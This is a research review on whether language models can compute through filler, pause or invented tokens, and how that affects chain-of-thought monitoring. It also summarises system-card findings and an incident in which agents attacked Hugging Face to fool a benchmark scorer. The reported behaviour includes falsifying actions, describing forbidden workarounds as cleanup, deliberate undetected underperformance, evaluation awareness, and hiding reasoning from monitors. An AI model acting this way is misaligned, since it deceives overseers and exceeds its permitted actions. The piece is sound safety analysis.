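When a model writes its own filler, each dot takes as long to generate as a word and usually helps less, so a reward for correct answers should favour words. A length penalty should favour fewer words, or none when the model can answer immediately, because it penalises 100 dots as much as 100 words. One exception is an exact length target like L1's. A model with a target of 1,000 tokens and a problem that needs 200 has to fill the remaining 800 with something, and the score doesn't depend on what it uses.

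A penalty on the content of the reasoning is more likely to favour filler, because a row of dots contains no statement for a monitor to flag. Even then, filler would help only with steps that the model can't do immediately but can do across the dots. Innocent-looking sentences also provide extra token positions, and would attract less attention. Training also can't reinforce filler that never appears in the model's attempts, and few models would spontaneously write 100 dots in the middle of a calculation.

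Filler that the developer inserts costs less than filler the model writes, because hardware can process it all at once. Baherwani and colleagues note that this suits current chips, whose computing speed is improving faster than their memory speed, although the savings depend on how a company runs the model. A company might therefore add filler to save money even if training would never lead its model to write any.

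### Rewarding Qwen3-235B for answers after filler

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether rewarding correct answers would teach a model to use filler when it couldn't reason in words. They trained all the weights of Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication and nested arithmetic. In the prompt, they told the model not to show its work but allowed it to write filler, and said it could "reason in an encoded manner" through its choice and order of filler tokens. They also gave it ten solved examples with randomly chosen kinds of filler.

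On multiplication, the model made 32 attempts at each problem, scoring 1 for an exactly correct product and 0 otherwise. The size of each update depended on

(score − average score) / average score

If 4 of the 32 attempts succeed, the average is 0.125, so each success counts +7 and each failure −1. If 16 succeed, the values are +1 and −1. Rare successes on hard problems therefore count the most, and filler would have the most room to help on those problems. The updates applied only to the answer tokens, so the model got no direct reward for choosing one filler over another. Its choice of filler could change only as a side effect, because the same weights produce the filler and the answers.

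The model nevertheless developed strong preferences. After about 30 training steps on multiplication, it settled on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie). On arithmetic, its preferences were still shifting late in training. Other results make it doubtful that the model had found the fillers that helped it most. Before training on multiplication, the NATO alphabet raised accuracy by 2.9 points, but after 114 steps it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Counting and ellipses now helped most, with gains of 2.0 and 1.7 points.

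Filler that the model wrote itself raised pass@8, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts, by only 1.07 points. Pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, hardly improved. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50 percent on both measures. A model with an even chance of solving any problem on each attempt also scores 50 percent on pass@1, but 99.6 percent on pass@8. A gain in pass@8 alone therefore suggests that the answers became more varied, not more accurate.

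Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model might use filler to consider several candidate answers internally, but they have no direct evidence. They acknowledge that greater variety between attempts is enough to explain the result. Writing different filler each time could by itself make a model's answers vary.

After training, the model solved 73.19 percent of 10,000 problems without filler, 73.62 percent with random numbers inserted for it and 73.30 percent with random numbers it wrote itself. Neither difference is statistically significant. Rewarding correct answers did improve the model's multiplication without chain of thought or filler, raising its accuracy from 42.0 to 66.5 percent when the prompt contained no solved examples. That improvement also reduces what a monitor can read, but the training did not teach the model to gain from filler.

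Training a model to imitate another model's use of filler didn't work either. Baherwani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on filler sequences and answers from Claude Opus 4.5, which does gain from filler. They tried counting and ellipses, trained on the whole output or only the answer, and used either all the problems or only those that Opus 4.5 had solved with filler. Qwen became more accurate and learned to reproduce the sequences, but it did just as well without them. Written reasoning includes intermediate steps that another model can learn from, whereas the numbers from 1 to 100 contain no record of what Opus 4.5 computed while writing them.

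Their tests of reasoning hidden within ordinary text, including the one with two maths problems at once, were mostly negative too.

These failures are good evidence that a lasting benefit from filler doesn't appear just because a model needs it. They are weaker evidence about other models, because Qwen3-235B gained from filler in only a narrow range of settings to begin with. A method that directly rewarded the choice of filler might also have found more useful sequences.

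### Pause tokens

Other researchers have deliberately trained models to use tokens that contain no words. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) concludes from earlier attempts that this is possible but "requires a carefully designed training signal". Pfau and colleagues' small models, for instance, needed examples with the intermediate sums written out.

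Goyal and colleagues introduced pause tokens in 2023. A pause token is a new token with no meaning of its own, whose vector the model can adjust during training. In the version that *PILOT* (2026) uses for comparison, eight pause tokens stand between the prompt and the answer. Training doesn't score the model's predictions at those positions, so the pause tokens can develop in whatever way improves the answer. According to Baherwani and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues found that pause tokens helped, but not in models that had gone through ordinary pretraining.

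Ramji and colleagues compared pause tokens with several other methods, including their own, Abstract Chain-of-Thought. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 (maths problems) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts). The token counts include the reasoning and the response.

| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 accuracy (percent) | Tokens | HotpotQA score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
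| Before further training | 82.4 | 1,205 | 51.1 | 527 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 | 49.0 | 173 |
| Stepwise removal of written reasoning | 88.6 | 169 | 52.7 | 136 |
| Written reasoning with reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 1,671 | 58.1 | 735 |
| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0 | 118 | 49.0 | 149 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0 | 173 | 53.7 | 174 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 144 | 58.8 | 171 |

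The model trained with pause tokens did worse than the untrained model here, and the same was true for the other two models Ramji and colleagues tested. They take this as support for Goyal and colleagues' finding that pause tokens need to be part of pretraining. But the untrained model wrote about 1,200 tokens per maths problem, so the result compares pause tokens with written reasoning and doesn't show whether pause tokens are better than answering with no extra tokens at all.

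Even when pause tokens help, hidden computation may not be the reason. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) put pause tokens between written reasoning steps and raised maths scores by up to 6 points in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They attribute the gain largely to what happens during training. In an artificial task, fine-tuning with pause tokens overwrote about a quarter as much of what the model had already learned as fine-tuning without them. They also found that the token next to a pause held more information about later steps. The model still wrote its steps in words, which a monitor could have read.

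### Removing written steps in stages

Another approach, which Deng and colleagues used in 2024, is to fine-tune models on full chains of thought, then gradually remove the steps until only the answer is left. Baherwani and colleagues report that this method reached over 50 percent accuracy on grade-school maths with no visible reasoning. In Ramji and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 82.4 to 88.6 percent with about a seventh of the tokens, but lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, Granite 4.0 Micro, from 71.4 to 69.8 percent.

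Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove that a version of this works for parity with a secret. The input is a list of bits, and the model must predict whether the number of ones at certain undisclosed positions is odd or even. Learning this from answers alone is extremely hard, because a guess that misses just one of the positions still predicts the answer no better than chance. With limited precision, no gradient-based method can learn the task this way from a number of examples that grows only as a fixed power of the input's length.

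Written steps make the problem much easier. If eight positions matter, the model can combine them into four pair results, then two, then one. Huang and colleagues first train with all seven results visible, and the first layer learns to combine the pairs. They then replace the four pair results with zeros, so the second layer has to work from what the first has computed internally. Replacing the next two results as well leaves only the answer for the third layer to produce. Removing a whole level at a time takes three stages instead of the seven needed to remove one result at a time. The zeros are fixed filler, and the model computes the replaced results at their positions.

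This may help explain why Qwen3-235B didn't learn to use filler. Its training signal depended only on whether the final product was right, while staged removal first teaches the intermediate results and then hides them. The proof applies to a simplified transformer whose connections Huang and colleagues designed to fit the task, so it doesn't show that the method is as reliable in a large language model. The proof also stays within the limit on depth, since combining eight bits takes three levels, one per layer. It doesn't show that training could move a chain of steps into a model with too few layers for it.

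### A private vocabulary

Abstract Chain-of-Thought gives a model 64 new tokens with no initial meaning and lets it write up to 128 of them in place of written reasoning. In the warm-up, each training example contains a question, a written chain of thought, a row of abstract tokens and an answer. The abstract tokens can attend to the written reasoning but the answer can't, so anything the answer takes from the reasoning has to come through the vectors at the abstract tokens. The model then learns to write abstract tokens from the question alone. Ramji and colleagues repeat both steps three times, then use reinforcement learning to reward sequences that lead to good responses, as judged by another language model.

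With this training, Qwen3-8B scored within two points of written reasoning on MATH-500 using less than a tenth as many tokens, and scored slightly higher on HotpotQA using less than a quarter as many. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 50.5 percent using 174 tokens, compared with 51.5 percent using 1,382 tokens for written reasoning.

Ramji and colleagues call the abstract tokens a kind of filler, but they can do more than fixed dots. The model chooses among 64 tokens, so each can carry up to 6 bits of what it has computed back to the first layer. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the abstract tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6 to 82.8 percent, so their order matters. The abstract tokens are therefore closer to encoded reasoning than fixed dots are. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, newly invented tokens don't count as readable, so a model could run well over 100 forward passes in a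 row without producing readable text.

Ramji and colleagues suggest that abstract tokens could give monitors something new to study, but someone would first have to work out what the tokens mean. Their paper shows that the model uses a few of them far more often than the rest, as people do with words, but this doesn't show what any of them means. Baherwani and colleagues say that this kind of training would invalidate CoT monitoring.

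A model is unlikely to end up with such a vocabulary by accident. The warm-up used 600,000 examples with written reasoning, and without the warm-up, reinforcement learning left accuracy on MATH-500 no higher than the untrained model's. However, it cut the tokens used per problem from 1,205 to 118 with no loss of accuracy, so most of these problems apparently need little written working. MATH-500 is therefore a weak test of whether abstract tokens can replace a long chain of thought.

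On AIME 2025, a harder maths competition, written reasoning scored 25.6 percent with an average of 9,343 tokens, and Abstract Chain-of-Thought scored 24.4 percent with an average of 3,438. The model can write at most 128 abstract tokens, so about 3,300 of the 3,438 were ordinary text in the response. The model probably used much of that text to work through the problem, and a monitor could read that reasoning.

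## How readable recent models' reasoning is, and how far developers rely on it

Outsiders can't retrain the models that companies sell, but a company can test a finished model by having a monitor read its reasoning and answer questions about what it did. OpenAI does this with tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's.

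### How a monitor's answers become a score

The tests come in three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use tasks with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome tests ask about something that OpenAI can check separately, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

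Process tests are the most relevant to filler tokens. If a model worked through the steps silently and wrote only dots, the monitor would have no written reasoning from which to identify the steps.

The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent of the cheating and clears 90 percent of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing, and one that guesses by coin flip scores about 0.25.

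OpenAI calculates the score for three monitors. One reads only the chain of thought, one sees only the model's actions and outputs, and one sees both. Longer chains of thought generally make a model easier to monitor, so OpenAI also compares models at equal lengths.

The score depends on the monitor as well as the model. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, and a better monitor might learn more from the same reasoning. On one set of impossible coding tasks, the monitor wrongly flagged some of Sol's honest solutions because the reasoning mentioned temporary hacks that Sol later removed. A model can therefore score lower for writing openly about bad ideas that it drops.

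Some scores are also based on very few cases. OpenAI reports an outcome test if the test includes at least three real cases of the behaviour, and with only three, a single miss lowers the monitor's catch rate from 100 to 67 percent. So the pattern across many tests is more reliable than any single result.

### Astra's shorter chains of thought

Averaged over all the tests, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from its chain of thought alone, at most lengths. It was also harder to monitor when the monitor saw everything, but easier when the monitor saw only actions.

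Most of the fall came from Astra writing less. At the medium reasoning setting, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, and it scored lower on almost every test. A monitor can only use what the model writes at the setting in use, so this comparison best describes the practical loss.

Comparing chains of equal length helps explain the gap. On three tests, including the impossible coding tasks, the gap largely closed once the chains were long enough. It remained on two others, one about destructive actions and one about a patient's opinion in a health question. In those two tests, the change OpenAI introduced shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed independent of the change.

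Wording was also a factor. In short chains on the coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more often said it was bypassing the rule. OpenAI finds Astra's wording more ambiguous but doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

Astra's better scores from actions alone are only partly good news. The improvement is real on two tests, where Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them. On another, it scored higher because it was worse than Sol at hiding a violation, and that kind of gain could disappear as models become more capable.

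### No sign that filler caused the fall

OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to shorter, less informative reasoning and to Astra's "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". Korbak and colleagues gave this propensity and necessity as their two reasons for expecting chains of thought to be monitorable.

This explanation doesn't link the fall to filler-like computation, and the results suggest that such computation isn't the cause. If Astra were using the words of its reasoning as filler, longer chains would give it more room for hidden computation, so we might expect the gap with Sol to persist or grow with length. On several tests, the gap shrank instead. An empty chain of thought also provides no extra token positions for hidden computation. Filler isn't needed to explain the gap on the two tests where it remained, since a hint can sway an answer with very little computation.

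A simpler explanation is that Astra can do more before it writes anything. When OpenAI switched reasoning off, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number and so had no room to reason in the answer. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the no-CoT time horizon may have grown about tenfold, which is at the high end of what the LessWrong estimates imply. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer customers a version with reasoning switched off, but Astra can still write very little when reasoning is on.

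Astra can also control the form of its reasoning much better than earlier models. OpenAI measured this by taking ordinary test questions and adding instructions about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5.

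Two of OpenAI's examples show why this figure should be interpreted carefully. In one, Astra had to alternate between capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. It did so throughout but still wrote out all the important steps, so a monitor could follow them. In the other, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse". Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it then answered correctly.

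That description is the closest thing to filler in these results, because it contains nothing about the problem. But the question mainly requires recalling a name, which Astra could probably have done without writing any reasoning. To test whether the description helped, OpenAI would have to compare Astra's accuracy with and without it on many questions that Astra can't answer immediately.

OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. It rose during reinforcement learning, more than it had in earlier models, alongside the improvement in answering without reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture aren't specifically responsible. That statement is only about control, so it doesn't settle whether greater depth contributed to the overall fall in monitorability, as Sheffield and colleagues think it may have.

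Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI told it to, including by deliberately underperforming without being detected. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could use unrelated text to hide the reasoning a task requires. This second finding supports the necessity argument for today's models.

### Alignment tests that rely on the same text

OpenAI decided to release Astra despite these results because it performed better than Sol on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour fits what its developers intend. Some of those tests depend on the chain of thought.

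In one test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with each model, and a monitor looked for misbehaviour, partly by reading the model's reasoning. It flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. If Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, some of that difference might be cases the monitor missed.

This is probably a small problem for the serious cases, such as deleting data without approval, because those actions leave other traces. It matters more for the minor cases, which fell from 19.46 to 13.62 percent of tasks. These include concealed uncertainty, which a monitor can hardly detect unless the model mentions its doubts in its reasoning.

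Other tests don't have this weakness. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard security problems and planted a tempting target that was off limits. Sol attacked it in 55.4 percent of attempts and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this is limited evidence about other situations, but the test did measure Astra's actions.

Readable reasoning can also show that a good test result is weaker evidence than it seems. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. If a future model stopped writing such thoughts down, its test results would look more trustworthy but wouldn't be. OpenAI warns that this kind of reasoning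 may not remain visible.

### What the Hugging Face transcripts revealed

The best recent test of the usefulness of written reasoning outside a planned experiment came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, who had earlier reported gains from filler, works for Redwood Research. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

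The reasoning helped to explain why the agents did it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the program that would score their work, and this seemed to be the main motive for about 60. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and hoped to find a way to fool the scorer. An outsider who hadn't seen the reasoning could easily have assumed that they wanted to steal the benchmark's answers.

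It also showed that agents often knew they were breaking the rules. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted one. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but rarely about deceiving people.

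The reasoning may have been more trustworthy than the record of actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified in small tests, but the agents made little effort to alter their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the models never learned to guard against a scorer reading them. They aren't sure, and say the agents may instead have picked up the idea from text about such scorers.

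This is encouraging for CoT monitoring because the agents wrote down a lot of incriminating material during a long, complicated operation. But it doesn't show whether they had to write it down or just tended to. The transcripts also can't show what the agents computed without writing it down, and they contain little evidence about Astra, which writes less.

Even readable reasoning was hard to use at this scale. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and individual passages often made little sense without a lot of context. In some quotations, Wijk and colleagues marked phrases whose meaning they couldn't determine. In six days at OpenAI, they used about $400,000 worth of AI computing, and their AI assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

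Those assistants were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an assistant didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. They also didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail, so the figures of 97 and 60 are approximate.

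The attack went on for days while the agents were writing all this. A chain of thought can help investigators afterwards, but it can prevent harm only if a monitor reads it in time and someone can act on the warning. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every internal use of Astra where the model has access to tools, including tests and training. The monitoring system can alert staff, who can stop the work.

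### One safeguard among several

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes alignment as the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra whenever the model can operate tools, which it says takes significant computing power. The monitor sees both the model's reasoning and its actions.

Reading the full record, rather than the reasoning alone, makes up for some of what the chain of thought no longer reveals. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor that was designed for the task and read the full record missed almost nothing, while monitors that read only the reasoning missed more. OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which has to decide which cases are urgent enough to alert the security team, did less well than the specialised monitor.

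Monitoring a model's actions is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning when the harm consists of doing a job badly. A model that deliberately weakens a piece of safety research may produce the same work as one that made an honest mistake, and OpenAI acknowledges that it would be difficult to tell the two apart from actions alone. Losing readable reasoning would therefore hurt monitoring most in these cases.

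OpenAI's main policy for protecting the chain of thought is to keep it out of grading, so that training doesn't directly reward or punish what the model writes there. The company is "fairly confident" that Astra faced no significant pressure of this kind. Yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning and its monitorability fell. The policy therefore isn't enough to keep reasoning readable, even if it prevents worse problems.

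If future models lose as much monitorability as Astra did, OpenAI expects it would soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking for ways to reverse the decline and considering alternatives such as reading a model's activations or training it to confess. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It hasn't said where that limit is, so outsiders can't yet check whether it keeps the promise.

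The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already recommended in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) that developers use monitorability as a key metric when deciding how to build and release models. OpenAI measured Astra's monitorability and published the result, but better alignment scores outweighed the decline. Unless developers set a threshold, a decline in monitorability can inform the decision to release a model but can't block it.

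OpenAI's record is difficult to compare with those of its competitors. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that every developer give outsiders access to chains of thought and publish four indicators. Naturalness and faithfulness concern the quality of the text, while detection and uplift (which here has nothing to do with filler) concern how well monitoring works. The paper's audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four. One of the main claims in an Anthropic risk report is that opaque reasoning is limited, and Google DeepMind has compared the monitorability of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, but neither result is comparable to OpenAI's scores for Astra.

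Outside testers face the same problem. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing but had no access to Sol's, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead. Its figures therefore can't show whether Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation more often than Sol's.

Competition makes common standards more important. Fortune reports that several safety experts worried less about the effect of looped layers on Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique much further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

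### What companies could disclose

In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to report opaque serial depth for all their general-purpose models, including unreleased prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood wants to catch worrying designs before they reach customers, and points out that abandoning a design costs a company less at an early stage.

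Companies would publish the range of depths across their models and explain how they calculated it. Outside inspectors might not need to see the designs, since they could interview employees. Employees would also have a way to report false claims to the inspectors.

Knowing a system's depth wouldn't be enough, because AI agents that read parts of each other's KV caches could exchange information that never appears in text while hardly increasing the depth of the whole system. Redwood Research therefore also wants companies to disclose whether agents use vectors to communicate or store memories.

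A second measure would compare what models can do with and without written reasoning. Past models show how much ability without a chain of thought usually rises as general ability rises. If a new architecture raises ability without a chain of thought by much more than that, it probably lets the model do an unusual amount of unwritten reasoning. This would separate the architecture's effect from general progress between model generations.

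Redwood Research also proposes stress tests, in which testers try to get a model to misbehave without revealing it in its reasoning. Other tests would use misbehaviour that has already occurred in practice. Researchers would look for the largest reasoning step that the model didn't write down, which is close to what a developer would want to know about hidden computation. In a more demanding version, auditors would receive a model with a known hidden flaw and try to work out what it does wrong, when and why.

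Companies would repeat the tests regularly, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts check them. They would also publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability, and reveal roughly how much of their research goes into architectures that could hide more reasoning. Redwood Research accepts that this would expose some trade secrets but thinks the public interest justifies it.

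The three main kinds of measurement would pick up different problems:

| Measurement | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque serial depth | A design that allows much longer hidden chains of computation, even before training | How much of the depth a model uses, and text with a hidden meaning |
| Tests without a chain of thought | Tasks that a model can do without writing, whatever its design | Ability that a model conceals, and whether it stays silent when free to write |
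| Monitorability scores | Whether a monitor can recognise known behaviour from what a model writes | Abilities that a model doesn't use in the tests, and behaviour that the tests don't cover |

These measures only partly capture the effects of filler. Filler adds almost nothing to a model's depth, so it would barely change a depth report. Tests without a chain of thought would reveal a gain from filler only if the testers also tried filler, which is easy to do. Monitorability scores would reflect it only if the model itself produced filler during the tests, or if a developer normally inserted it.
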